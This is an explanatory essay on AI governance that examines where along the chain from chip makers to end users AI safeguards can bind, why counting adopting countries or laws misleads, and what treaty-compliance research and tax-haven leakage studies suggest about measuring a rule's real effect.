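# How to tell whether an AI safeguard covers the places where harm is decided

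## What an AI safeguard can reach, and why counting adopters misleads

An AI safeguard is a law, treaty, technical standard, contract term or company commitment meant to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Governments and companies have produced many. American state legislators alone introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026). The bills covered subjects including faked videos, biased decision software and AI systems that escape human control.

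An AI safeguard prevents harm only where it is binding, meaning that someone behaves differently because of it, and where that person can cause or stop the harm. Rather few people, in rather few places, decide whether a dangerous system gets built and who gets to use it. If a hundred countries with no AI developers adopted a strict rule on training, nothing would change, but one government with authority over the right chip maker could change a good deal. Observers often count how many countries have an AI law or have signed a declaration, which is a poor measure of coverage, the share of harm-relevant activity that a rule reaches.

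### From the chip to the victim

In an imaginary case, a company in country A trains a general-purpose model, which can write text and computer code on almost any subject. It runs the model from a data centre in country B. A customer in country C uses the model to break into a hospital's computers there. Someone can still cause or prevent the harm at several stages, or decision points, between the making of the chips and the break-in. Curl and Rozenshtein sort the people at these points by role rather than by company, because one company can play several roles. Google, for example, rents out computing power, owns a large store of training data in YouTube, trains models and sells applications built on them.

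The chain starts with the sale of specialised chips, which depends on very few companies. Nvidia holds 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that leading factories use to print them. A refusal to sell could prevent the imaginary system from being built. The governments of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands are best placed to order one. The United States has done so since late 2022 through export controls, but it has changed its policy repeatedly, and the latest announcement as of March 2026 allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. A ban also stops cancer models along with weapons models, because a chip seller cannot tell which will be built.

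The next stage is training, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes in two phases. In the first, a model learns from billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In the second, the model is refined for particular uses. The developer can prevent harm during training by removing dangerous material from the data, training the model to refuse certain requests, or stopping the training. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider can prevent harm too. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that business, and they already meter each customer's use for billing. They can also cut a customer off at once, whereas an export ban takes time to have an effect. Country A can give orders to the developer, and the United States can give orders to the three cloud providers. A 2023 American executive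 order required the owners of very large computing clusters to report them to the government, but President Trump rescinded it in January 2025.

A developer's own staff may use a finished model before any customer sees it. Outsiders know least about this decision point, and Bengio and colleagues single out internal use as an area where the public and policymakers have little information. Only the developer can prevent harm here, and only a government with authority over the developer can order it to, assuming that government finds out. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, addresses the problem indirectly. It requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents, protects employee whistleblowers, and lets the state's attorney general sue for up to $1 million.

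Then the company decides how to release the model. If it keeps the trained parameters on machines it controls, it can still refuse a request or close an account later. If it publishes them as an open-weight model, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. The company then loses those controls over every copy, and so does any government that was relying on them.

If the company in country A keeps control, customer access is a separate decision point. The developer, or another firm that has built a product on the model, can check who the customer is, watch for suspicious requests and block them. Country A can order the developer to do this, and country B can order the data centre to stop serving a particular client. If the product belongs to a regulated trade, an agency may already have the authority. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that American regulators of medicines, road vehicles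 and securities can apply much of their present law to AI products.

At the final use, the customer is the person who can most obviously prevent the harm, and country C can prosecute. But prosecution comes after the hospital has lost its computers, and the attacker may have hidden behind anonymous accounts and foreign servers. Other harms also require things such as chemicals, a courier or an audience, which gives marketplaces and social networks a last chance to intervene.

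Lawyers' rule of thumb for choosing among these people is to put the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For deliberate misuse, that seems to be the user. The rule helps less when nobody can find the user. Pressure then moves back up the chain, towards companies that are easier to find and tools that are less precise.

### Which government may give the order

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it, and most of the difficulty with AI safeguards abroad arises because a state can make rules for places where it can't enforce them. For a long time, a state's authority to make rules mainly covered conduct on its own territory. Rules for conduct elsewhere have since become increasingly common, as the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) records, partly because people move more and multinational companies have multiplied.

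Three grounds do most of the work. Territory covers people, property and conduct inside the country. Nationality covers a state's own citizens abroad and, as Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, explains, its companies as well. The effects ground covers conduct abroad that has substantial consequences at home; American courts built it up in competition cases from 1945 on, and European authorities later used it against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. (States also claim authority over attacks on their nationals or their security, and over a few crimes such as genocide.)

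In the imaginary case, territory gives A jurisdiction over the training run, B over the data centre, and C over both the customer and the hospital. Nationality lets A regulate what its company does in B. If the data centre belongs to a firm from a fourth country, that country can regulate the firm too. Effects let C regulate the company in A, because the damage happened in C. The European Union's AI Act takes roughly this last approach. The passage cited in *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) applies the Act to companies in other countries when people in the Union use what their systems produce.

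All three governments may have valid rules, but their powers to enforce them differ greatly. In a 1927 case about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form" on another's territory without permission, and that judgment is still the leading authority. Country C therefore cannot send inspectors to A or switch off machines in B. It can act against whatever the company has in C, such as an office, a bank account or paying customers. A large market gives a government real leverage. A country where the company has no staff and little revenue can do little to enforce its law unless A or B agrees to help.

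Criddle also objects on principle. He argues that a state violates another people's right to self-determination when it imposes laws on them that they have not accepted, and he counts the Union's constraints on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI among his examples. He does not object when a state regulates its own nationals abroad or applies norms that the other people has already accepted by treaty. This is a minority position, and he concedes that few international lawyers dispute the wide authority states now claim. But governments do sometimes resist. When the United States passed a law in 1996 to penalise foreign firms dealing in property that Cuba had expropriated, the affected states protested and passed statutes to block it, and the United States eventually suspended enforcement. Kamminga adds that states have never agreed on exactly what the effects ground contains. Country C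 would have a stronger legal basis under a treaty that A had joined than under its own statute.

### What trackers and lists of signatories count

Several organisations track AI rules around the world. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) collects initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, tracks laws and policies but warns that its tracker does not include every initiative. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), is the usual source for a single comparable figure. By its count, the United States passed 25 AI-related laws between 2016 and 2025, more than any other country in the G20 group of large economies. South Korea passed 17, and China passed one.

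According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), the compilers of these numbers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then check the results with AI-based text analysis and by hand. They include only enacted laws and count each law once, however many AI provisions it has. Both organisations caution that the total does not measure how important the laws are.

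Counts of AI laws deserve more caution than they usually get. The count of one law for China presumably misses the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content, because regulators rather than the legislature finalised them in March 2025. The count of 25 American laws excludes state laws, which Stanford HAI tallies separately, so it omits SB 53, one of the few American laws aimed directly at the companies that train the most capable models. Some AI laws are also not safeguards. Among the examples in the *Index*, a Japanese law exists mainly to promote AI research and use. An American one makes it a crime to distribute intimate images without consent and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a report. It may well bind platforms, but it does not regulate model training. Montana's Right to Compute Act is meant to protect residents' use of computing power from undue government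 restriction.

Lists of signatories have a similar weakness. At the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, 60 countries signed a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Developers in those two countries had released about half of the roughly 3,700 AI models in Stanford HAI's regional totals up to 2025 (1,618 American and 229 British). The comparison is crude, since the totals mix minor models with major ones and undercount some poorer regions, but it shows that a long list of signatories can leave out much of the activity. Signing a declaration of this kind also doesn't oblige anyone at any decision point to take a particular action.

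Even a perfect list of laws would not show whether they are enforced. Curl and Rozenshtein ask whether an agency exists with the legal power, expertise and budget to catch violators, and they cite deterrence research that found the certainty of punishment matters far more than its severity. They suggest that an unenforceable rule, which a tracker would still count, may be worse than none because it creates an illusion of oversight while the harmful practice continues.

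### Arbitrage, havens and the offshore comparison

Counting adopters also ignores how the people a rule targets can respond to it. One response is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays much the same. For example, if country B imposes strict duties on data centres, the company can move the same model, with the same customers, to machines in country D. This need not break any law. A haven is a jurisdiction that attracts such activity by offering lighter rules or secrecy. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), compares AI developers to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles further along the coast. He expects some developers who find safety audits too burdensome to move instead of giving up, though he names none that has.

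Brian Nussbaum (2023) had earlier given the fullest version of the idea in *Offshore*, which compared regulating AI with fighting money laundering. Offshore finance splits ownership into pieces and puts each piece where the law suits it. A trust in Liechtenstein might own a company in Jersey that controls others in the Cayman Islands, while an oligarch at the end of the chain keeps the use of a yacht. Nussbaum imagined a firm doing the same with AI to sell election disinformation in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. No single government sees the whole operation, and each may find little to object to in its own part.

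He thought the two fields were alike because money and data both cross borders almost instantly, are hard to find or seize, and require many governments to cooperate in investigating them. Havens can also be domestic. Within the United States, Delaware is a haven for companies and South Dakota for trusts, and he saw little reason to expect state AI laws to fare differently. His remedies also came from finance, and included large firms that police their own customers, joint task forces, whistleblowers and journalists. He acknowledged that these may not work very well, since they have not worked very well against money laundering.

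Nussbaum had almost no AI cases to support the analogy with finance in 2023. His one concrete example, OpenAI's temporary withdrawal of ChatGPT from Italy, shows a company leaving a regulated market rather than moving to a haven to keep serving it. A shell company also needs only a file in a registry, while training a leading model takes a building full of scarce chips, and some of these sites are visible from satellites. The analogy therefore seems weak for training a model but better for using a finished one, as the disinformation firm he describes was doing.

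Nussbaum had a partial answer in the case of shipping. Cargo ships are enormous and easy to track, yet their owners register a disproportionate number of them in Panama and Liberia, under "flags of convenience", to escape costly rules on safety and labour. Tracking the ships did not prevent this, because the owners had moved the ships' legal home. An AI company can likewise change where it is incorporated, which weakens the nationality ground and costs little. Moving its machines to escape a territorial rule costs far more. The effects ground is the hardest to escape, since the hospital stays in country C wherever the company registers, but it is also the ground for which C depends most on other governments for enforcement.

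## Measuring whether a rule changes what happens

The more a rule costs a company, the more likely the company is to move its legal home or its machines to escape it. Some rules cost companies almost nothing because the companies already do what the rules require. Companies don't leave a country over such a rule, but it doesn't make anyone safer. Economists call a rule that does change behavior a binding constraint.

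### When a rule binds

Suppose a developer spends x million dollars a year on safety. It chooses x to make its total cost, C(x), as low as possible. The total includes the spending itself and the losses the developer expects from accidents, lawsuits and departing customers, which shrink as it spends more. A government then sets a minimum, r, and the developer's problem becomes:

minimise C(x) subject to x ≥ r

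Suppose the expected losses are 100/x, so that C(x) = x + 100/x. Without a rule, the developer spends 10, which minimizes its total cost at 20. If the government requires it to spend at least 8, it still spends 10, so the constraint is slack and the rule changes nothing. If the government requires at least 20, the constraint binds: the developer spends exactly 20, and its total cost rises to 25.

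The constraint's shadow price is what a slightly higher minimum would cost the developer. With a minimum of 8 the shadow price is zero, because raising the minimum to 8.1 would still leave the developer at 10. With a minimum of 20 it is 0.75: one more dollar of required spending costs the developer a dollar and saves it about 25 cents in expected losses. (In calculus terms, the shadow price of a binding minimum is the slope of C at r, here 1 − 100/20².)

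A binding rule also gives the developer a reason to escape it. The minimum of 20 costs the developer 5 million dollars a year in total, so it would gain by moving to a country without the rule if the move cost less than that. The usual argument for having a rule is that the developer doesn't count the losses of outsiders, such as a hospital whose computers go down, unless someone makes it pay for them.

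A slack rule may still be useful as insurance. If customers stopped caring about safety and the expected losses fell to 36/x, the developer would want to spend only 6, and the old minimum of 8 would start to bind. The rule then helps only if the government enforces the minimum once the developer has begun to resent it.

### A rough measure of net effect

A safeguard usually covers many companies at once. Some would have complied anyway, some change their ways, and some move the activity elsewhere. A simple formula can keep track of them. It is illustrative, a piece of bookkeeping with invented inputs, and nobody has fitted it to data:

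net effect = c(1 − q)e(1 − Lk)

The result is the share of all expected harm that the rule removes. For example, expected harm worldwide might total 100 units when a country that hosts most of the dangerous activity adopts a rule. Coverage, c, is 0.70, so 70 units come from activity that the rule reaches. Half of that activity would meet the rule's standard without any rule (q = 0.5), which leaves 35 units. The rule cuts the remaining risk by 60% (e = 0.6), or 21 units. A tenth of the suppressed activity then reappears where the rule does not apply (L = 0.1), and it is as dangerous as what it replaced (k = 1). This adds back 2.1 units, so the net reduction is 18.9 units, or 18.9% of all expected harm.

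The table compares this case with three others, keeping e at 0.6.

| Case | c | q | L | k | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forty adopters with little of the activity | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 | 1.7% |
| One adopter with most of the activity | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 18.9% |
| The same adopter, but nearly everyone complied already | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9% |
| The same adopter, with leakage of one third to something three times as dangerous | 0.70 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 3 | 0% |

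The rule adopted by forty countries does about a tenth as much good as the rule with a single adopter. But coverage can be as misleading as a count of adopters. It is 0.70 in each of the other three cases, even though the rule in one of them only formalizes what companies were already doing.

In the last case, the whole gain disappears even though two thirds of the suppressed activity never comes back. The rule breaks even when L equals 1/k and does net harm when L is higher. k could plausibly be above 1 if a developer that must screen its customers turns some away and they switch to an open-weight model on rented machines, where nobody screens them. But k can also be below 1 if the people who leave have to settle for a much weaker model.

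The formula is most sensitive to q when q is high. If q in the third case were 0.92, the net effect would be 3.0%, and if it were 0.98, the effect would be 0.8%. An observer who can't tell 92% prior compliance from 98% therefore can't estimate the benefit to within a factor of four. And q is hard to observe because it depends on what people would have done without the rule.

### High compliance and shallow promises

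Scholars of international law have argued over something very like q since the early 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) adopted the working assumption that states generally try to keep their treaties. They did not think anyone could prove this, and asked how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they found the assumption plausible because officials save time by following a settled rule, negotiators shape treaties to suit their own governments, and most governments feel some obligation to do what they promised.

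Chayes and Chayes argued that when states do fall short, it is usually because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to comply, or the obligation takes years to carry out, and seldom because the state is deliberately cheating. For instance, the world trade agreement of the time banned import quotas, so American lawyers arranged for Japanese steel producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily", and it was hard to say whether anyone had broken the agreement. Lack of means was a problem under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half the members had fully reported their consumption of those chemicals, and most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the figures without technical help. If Chayes and Chayes are right, clearer drafting and practical assistance will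 do more good than punishment.

The best-known answer came three years later from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but denied that this shows much. Their analogy was a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either place, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to join, and they avoid promises they expect to break.

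The board member needed a measure of difficulty. For treaties, Downs and colleagues proposed "depth", the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. States can comply perfectly with a shallow treaty while changing little or nothing. By this standard, several celebrated agreements look modest. The first Soviet-American agreement to limit strategic missiles froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly the existing level. Its successor, SALT II, required cuts in launchers and bombers but left room for the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the reduction in emissions covered by the Montreal Protocol came before ratification.

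They also had a theoretical reason to expect deep treaties to need enforcement. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to cut them, but each can gain for a while by keeping its own tariffs up as the other's come down. Threatening to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut. For deeper cuts, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even a threat to suspend it permanently cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. On this account, states unwilling to enforce deep treaties will sign shallow ones, and researchers who then see high compliance without enforcement may conclude that enforcement was never needed.

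Oil tankers are a good example for this argument, although the other camp used it first. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all tankers complied, even though the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The example gives some support to both camps because the new rule was both easier to check and much more expensive to break.

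Downs and colleagues chose their cases as counterexamples, not as typical cases. They conceded that some deep agreements, including the missile and troop reductions at the end of the Cold War, had little enforcement, though the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to say what would have happened otherwise. They also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

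Chayes and Chayes had themselves accepted most of what the selection argument requires. They wrote that a state need not join a treaty that does not suit it, and that negotiators may loosen the terms when they doubt that an essential party would comply. The two camps disagree mainly about how to respond to non-compliance, and the right response probably depends on who is failing to comply. A government without engineers who can inspect an AI model needs help, whereas a developer that saves money by skipping a test needs an incentive to run it. In either case, a high compliance rate is not evidence that a safeguard works until someone has estimated how much of the compliance would have happened anyway.

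### What signing did to members of the IMF

Two political scientists each made that kind of estimate for a single treaty article and reached different answers from much the same data. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) founding agreement commits members that accept it not to restrict payments for imports, interest and other current transactions. A member can wait as long as it likes before accepting, but cannot formally withdraw afterwards.

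Countries that had signed the commitment restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, compared with 76% for countries that had not signed. These raw figures cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signing can't account for the whole 50-point gap, because richer and more stable economies find it easier both to sign and to comply.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, compared countries using a statistical model that controlled for swings in export and import prices, the balance of payments, foreign reserves, economic growth, borrowing from the IMF and the time since a country had last imposed restrictions. The predicted probability of restrictions was 0.87 for a country that had not signed and 0.69 for one that had, a difference of 18 percentage points. The difference peaked at about 27 points two years after a country's last restrictions and had almost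 disappeared by the sixth year.

Simmons attributed the result to reputation. A government that has signed and then blocks payments looks unreliable to investors and suppliers, and it most needs to show it is reliable just after lifting restrictions. Her other results fit an explanation based on markets better than one based on IMF pressure. Signatories were more likely to break the rule when their neighbours were breaking it, and those borrowing from the IMF broke it more often than the rest, even though the IMF could in principle have used its loans as leverage. She said in a footnote that she had not corrected for the possibility that the circumstances that led governments to comply had also led them to sign.

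Von Stein (2005) examined that possibility in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*. She compared the problem to testing a drug by letting people decide whether to take it. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so comparing the two groups would mix up the effect of the drug with the effect of the disease. Governments likewise choose whether to sign a treaty, and some of their reasons, such as a finance minister's conversion to free markets, do not appear in any data set.

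A simple count already suggested this. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% about four years before they signed. In those last four years, their behavior was not statistically different from that of countries that had already signed. IMF staff had encouraged this sequence, usually pressing members to remove their restrictions before urging them to accept Article VIII.

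To separate the effect of signing from the unmeasured reasons for signing, von Stein estimated three equations together. One predicts whether a country signs, another whether a signatory restricts payments, and the third whether a non-signatory does. Each has an error term, which represents everything missing from the data. If countries that are unexpectedly willing to sign also restrict payments less than their economies would predict, the error terms are negatively correlated, and some unmeasured factor probably affects both decisions. The correlation was −0.53 for signatories, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and −0.34 for non-signatories, which could be.

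She then calculated how likely an average non-signatory would be to restrict payments if it had signed and everything else about it, measured or not, had stayed the same. In the first year after lifting restrictions, signing lowered that probability by 13 percentage points. From the second year on, signing made almost no difference, whereas the conventional method estimated a 23-point reduction for the second year. Depending on the year, selection accounted for between 31% and 95% of the conventional estimate. She concluded that signing mostly works as a screen that helps investors identify governments that already meant to keep payments open.

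Another possible explanation for the early fall in restrictions is that governments were preparing to sign, in which case the treaty did change their behaviour, but before they signed. Von Stein gave several reasons to doubt this. Countries behaved best in the year they signed and somewhat worse afterwards, which is not what we would expect from governments trying to build a reputation. Countries that would one day sign also restricted payments less than countries that never did, even long before signing. These are good reasons, but they don't rule out that some governments liberalised in order to qualify. Similarly, an AI company that begins testing its models two years before a testing law takes effect may be preparing for the law, or it may have been careful all along.

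In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can screen and constrain at the same time, so evidence of screening does not count against constraint. They also objected that the statistical method depends on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed. They argued that selection bias explains little of the gap between the two sets of results.

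The count of restrictions before signing doesn't depend on the disputed method and is probably the firmest evidence in the exchange. It shows that much of the change in behaviour came before the legal commitment. Whether the commitment then stopped governments from slipping back is still unresolved. The two sides' estimates for the first year after liberalisation are fairly close, at 18 and 13 points. They disagree about the following years, which matter most if a rule's main value is in preventing later reversals.

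### Putting numbers on q, L and k

In the IMF case, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Just before signing, about 69% of the future signatories were already free of restrictions, so a baseline at that moment gives q = 0.69. A baseline a few years earlier gives q = 0.30, which more than doubles 1 − q, the share left for the treaty to change. The later baseline is right unless governments liberalised in order to sign, in which case the earlier one is.

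Downs and colleagues suggested estimating what would have happened without a treaty either from the situation when states signed it or by projecting the trend of the preceding years. They called both methods crude. Suppose the share of AI developers that test their models for dangerous abilities before release rises from 60% to 70% to 80% in the three years before a testing law, and reaches 92% in the year after. Measured from the last year before the law, the gain is 12 points. Measured against the earlier trend, which would have reached 90% without the law, the gain is 2 points. It is better to report both figures and look for evidence to choose between them, such as company policies dated before anyone proposed the law.

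Many AI laws apply only above a threshold for computing power, revenue or users. Companies just below it can also serve as a comparison group, because they have similar technology and customers but no legal duty. If they adopt the same tests at the same pace as companies above it, the law probably isn't the cause. The comparison is unreliable if the smaller companies are preparing to cross the threshold or deliberately staying below it.

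A headcount of compliant companies can badly overstate q. If nineteen of twenty developers already tested their models, the headcount gives a q of 0.95. But if the twentieth accounts for 30% of the risk, q is 0.70, and a rule that makes that company test its models achieves six times as much as the headcount implies. The rule's effect depends on the company at the margin, meaning the next one whose behaviour could still change. Lobbying can offer a clue, since a company that fights hard to delay a rule may face a high shadow price. The clue is imperfect, because companies also oppose rules that would only add paperwork or that might lead to stricter ones.

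Estimating leakage requires measuring activity in both the country with the rule and the countries it might move to. Suppose that in the year after a new rule, a regulated use of computing falls by 100 units in country A and rises by 40 in country D. If use in D was already growing by 10 a year, the rule moved about 30 units, and L is 30/100, or 0.3. Economists have measured leakage this way in banking, where lenders have to report their loans. AI companies report far less about who uses their machines and for what, and activity that moved to avoid attention will be the hardest to find. An estimate made soon after a rule takes effect will also tend to be too low, because moving takes time.

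To estimate k, a researcher could send the same set of dangerous requests to the service that customers left and to the one they joined. If the old service completed 2% of them and the new one completes 6%, k is about 3, counting only the difference in the models' behaviour. The true figure is probably higher, because customers choose whether to move, just as governments chose the treaty in the IMF case, so those who move are not a random sample. Someone planning an attack has more reason to escape screening than someone writing a cookery book, so a small amount of leakage can account for a large share of the danger.

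Even perfect compliance does not measure e, the reduction in risk among those who change their behaviour. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the international whaling convention fully respected its quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high. A testing law could fail in the same way if every company ran the required tests but the tests missed the dangerous abilities.

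### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Regulators can count cases of common harms such as fraud before and after a rule, but catastrophes are too rare for this to work. If a rule halves the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5%, the chance of ten years without one rises only from about 90% to 95%. A decade without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the rule worked. Analysts have to rely instead on near misses, tests and expert judgement, which are all indirect evidence about the risk of disaster.

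The risk of catastrophe also doesn't always shrink in proportion to a safeguard's coverage. For accidents, it roughly does. If ten developers each run a small, separate risk of causing one, a rule that makes seven of them safe removes about 70% of the danger. But a determined attacker needs only one supplier. If nine of the ten refuse him and the tenth has a model good enough for the job, he goes to the tenth, and 90% coverage has done little more than delay him. If the tenth supplier's model is too weak, the same coverage may prevent the attack altogether. For this kind of harm, it is better to measure residual capacity, which is the capability left outside the safeguard compared with what the harmful act requires.

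The formula also treats its terms as independent, and they often aren't. A stricter rule should reduce risk further among those who obey it, but they also give up more by obeying, so more people have a reason to leave. In the single-large-adopter case, suppose the government tightens the rule so that e rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and leakage rises from 0.1 to 0.4 as a result. The net effect falls from 18.9% to 16.8%.

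Rules also interact. Suppose that checking customers' identities would stop 60% of attacks and monitoring their requests would also stop 60%. If the two work independently, together they stop 84%, so whichever comes second adds only 24 points. Scoring each rule alone and adding the results would give an impossible total of 120%. Other rules do little unless they are combined. A duty to report dangerous incidents prevents nothing directly if no agency can act on the reports, and an agency with the power to suspend a model will rarely use it well if nobody tells it about incidents. Each of these rules would score close to zero on its own, although the pair might be valuable.

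Rules can also lead to later rules, which a measurement at a single date will miss. In 1985 governments signed a convention on the ozone layer that required only cooperation on research, information exchange and the like. It must have had almost no immediate effect on emissions. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added a 50% cut in the main ozone-destroying chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out completely by the same date. Chayes and Chayes saw this as a sensible strategy of starting with a low obligation and raising it with experience. But the evidence from Downs and colleagues that most of the early reductions came before ratification suggests that the first binding limits may have followed industry rather than led it.

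## What tax havens showed about partial coverage

Banks in tax havens and elsewhere report how much money foreigners deposit with them. Havens are therefore one of the few cases in which researchers have measured how much activity moved to places a new rule did not cover. Since 2009 governments have tried treaties with individual havens, then automatic reporting of bank accounts, and most recently a minimum tax on large companies. Each left out some jurisdictions, but the gaps did much more damage in some cases than in others.

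### Twelve treaties per haven

French banks report their customers' investment income to the French tax authorities, so savers cannot hide it, but Swiss banks used to report nothing and France had to rely on savers to declare the income themselves. From the late 1990s the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that sets international tax standards, urged tax havens to sign treaties agreeing to hand over bank information on request. Most havens declined until the financial crisis. In April 2009 the G20 threatened economic sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties, and the OECD listed 42 havens that fell short. Within five days all of them had promised to comply, and the G20 declared the era of bank secrecy over.

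Havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of 2009. Johannesen and Zucman (2014) made the first statistical study of their effects in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*. They counted 52 havens and around 220 countries and territories, so a complete network would have needed about 11,000 treaties. Almost a third of the treaties havens signed that year were with other havens. These counted towards the 12 that each haven had to sign, but they didn't help countries such as France or Germany.

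Even a treaty with the right partner was fairly weak. To get information from Switzerland, France had to name a taxpayer and have a well-documented suspicion, and it could not ask for a list of French customers. The United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

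### Where the deposits went

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which gathers banking statistics from around the world, gave Johannesen and Zucman restricted data on deposits in 13 havens. For each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, they could see how much French residents held in Switzerland, how much German residents held in Luxembourg, and so on. The 13 havens held about 75% of the deposits in the 18 havens that report to the BIS.

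Total deposits in those 18 havens stayed at around $2,700 billion from 2007 to 2011. Deposits fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard, and rose by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two. Rich countries that signed more treaties with the havens did no better at bringing their residents' money home.

To separate the effect of a treaty from the effects of the financial crisis, Johannesen and Zucman estimated this equation:

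log(D) = α + β × Signed + γ + θ + ε

D is the amount that residents of one country hold in one haven at the end of a quarter. "Signed" is 1 if the two have a treaty by then and 0 otherwise. The term γ accounts for anything permanent about the pair, such as distance or a shared language, and θ accounts for anything that affected all pairs in the same quarter. The coefficient β measures the change in deposits after a treaty relative to the change in pairs that had no treaty. It was −0.116, a fall of about 11%. After the first three quarters the fall was about 17%, probably because most treaties took three to five quarters to enter into force.

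Some havens instead changed their own banking laws so that old treaties began to allow the same exchange of information, but deposits did not change in response. Savers apparently reacted more to the news of a treaty than to the law itself.

Johannesen and Zucman then looked for the missing money. They found that each additional treaty a country signed with a haven raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with that country, but not in havens that already had one. The increase was largest, at 1.8%, in havens that had also stayed out of the European Union's Savings Directive, an earlier scheme under which participating havens withheld tax on Europeans' interest.

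These estimates allow a rough calculation of leakage. Suppose French residents hold 100 units offshore, 10 of them in a haven that now signs a treaty with France. An 11% fall removes 1.1 units from that haven. Johannesen and Zucman estimated that a treaty with a haven of that size would raise French deposits in the other havens by about 1.2% on average, which on the remaining 90 units is also about 1.1. Leakage is then close to 1, and since the money is no easier to tax in the other havens, the net effect is close to zero. The two percentages come from separate regressions with wide margins of error, so the true leakage could be well below 1.

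After France and Switzerland strengthened their treaty in August 2009, someone recorded one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager had concluded that it was too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, so he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money returned to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

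Johannesen and Zucman found no sign that havens had signed treaties with countries whose residents were already withdrawing their deposits. Earlier growth in deposits did not predict which pairs of havens and countries would sign. Deposits that banks place with one another, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, also did not change after a treaty.

The evidence for shifting is weaker than the evidence for the 11% fall. In their strictest test, Johannesen and Zucman controlled for anything that affected a particular country or a particular haven in a particular year. The direct effect of a treaty was still about 11%, but the estimated shift to other havens dropped to 0.4% per treaty and could have been due to chance. However, this test excludes any inflow that a haven received from all countries at once, and some of that was probably shifting. The steady total and the contrast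 between Guernsey and Cyprus still suggest that much of the money moved to other havens, but the exact figure is unreliable.

The deposit figures also include the cash of multinational companies, which the treaties did not affect. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, their holdings fell by about 22%. So most of the hidden money stayed where it was, perhaps because its owners thought they were still unlikely to be caught. The figures leave out shares and bonds, which made up about three quarters of foreigners' funds in Switzerland.

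When a French saver holds a Swiss account through a shell company in Panama, the BIS records the money as Panamanian. Almost a quarter of all haven deposits, around $550 billion, belonged on paper to residents of other havens. A shell company offers no protection from a treaty, because the Swiss bank must know who is behind it and tell France on request. Johannesen and Zucman estimated that a French treaty with Switzerland could have cut French savers' shell-company deposits there by as much as 45%. That estimate assumes that French savers owned a tenth of the shell-company deposits in Switzerland, which nobody could check. If the estimate is roughly right, the 11% understates how strongly evaders reacted.

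Swiss records offer little evidence that savers left their money abroad and started paying tax on it. Between 2006 and 2011, the share of interest that EU residents declared to their home countries rose no faster for countries with a new Swiss treaty than for countries without one, and was still only about 10 to 20%. The OECD reported almost €14 billion in additional tax from offshore account holders between 2009 and 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculated that this would represent about $350 billion of disclosed assets, out of roughly $6,000 billion that households held in havens.

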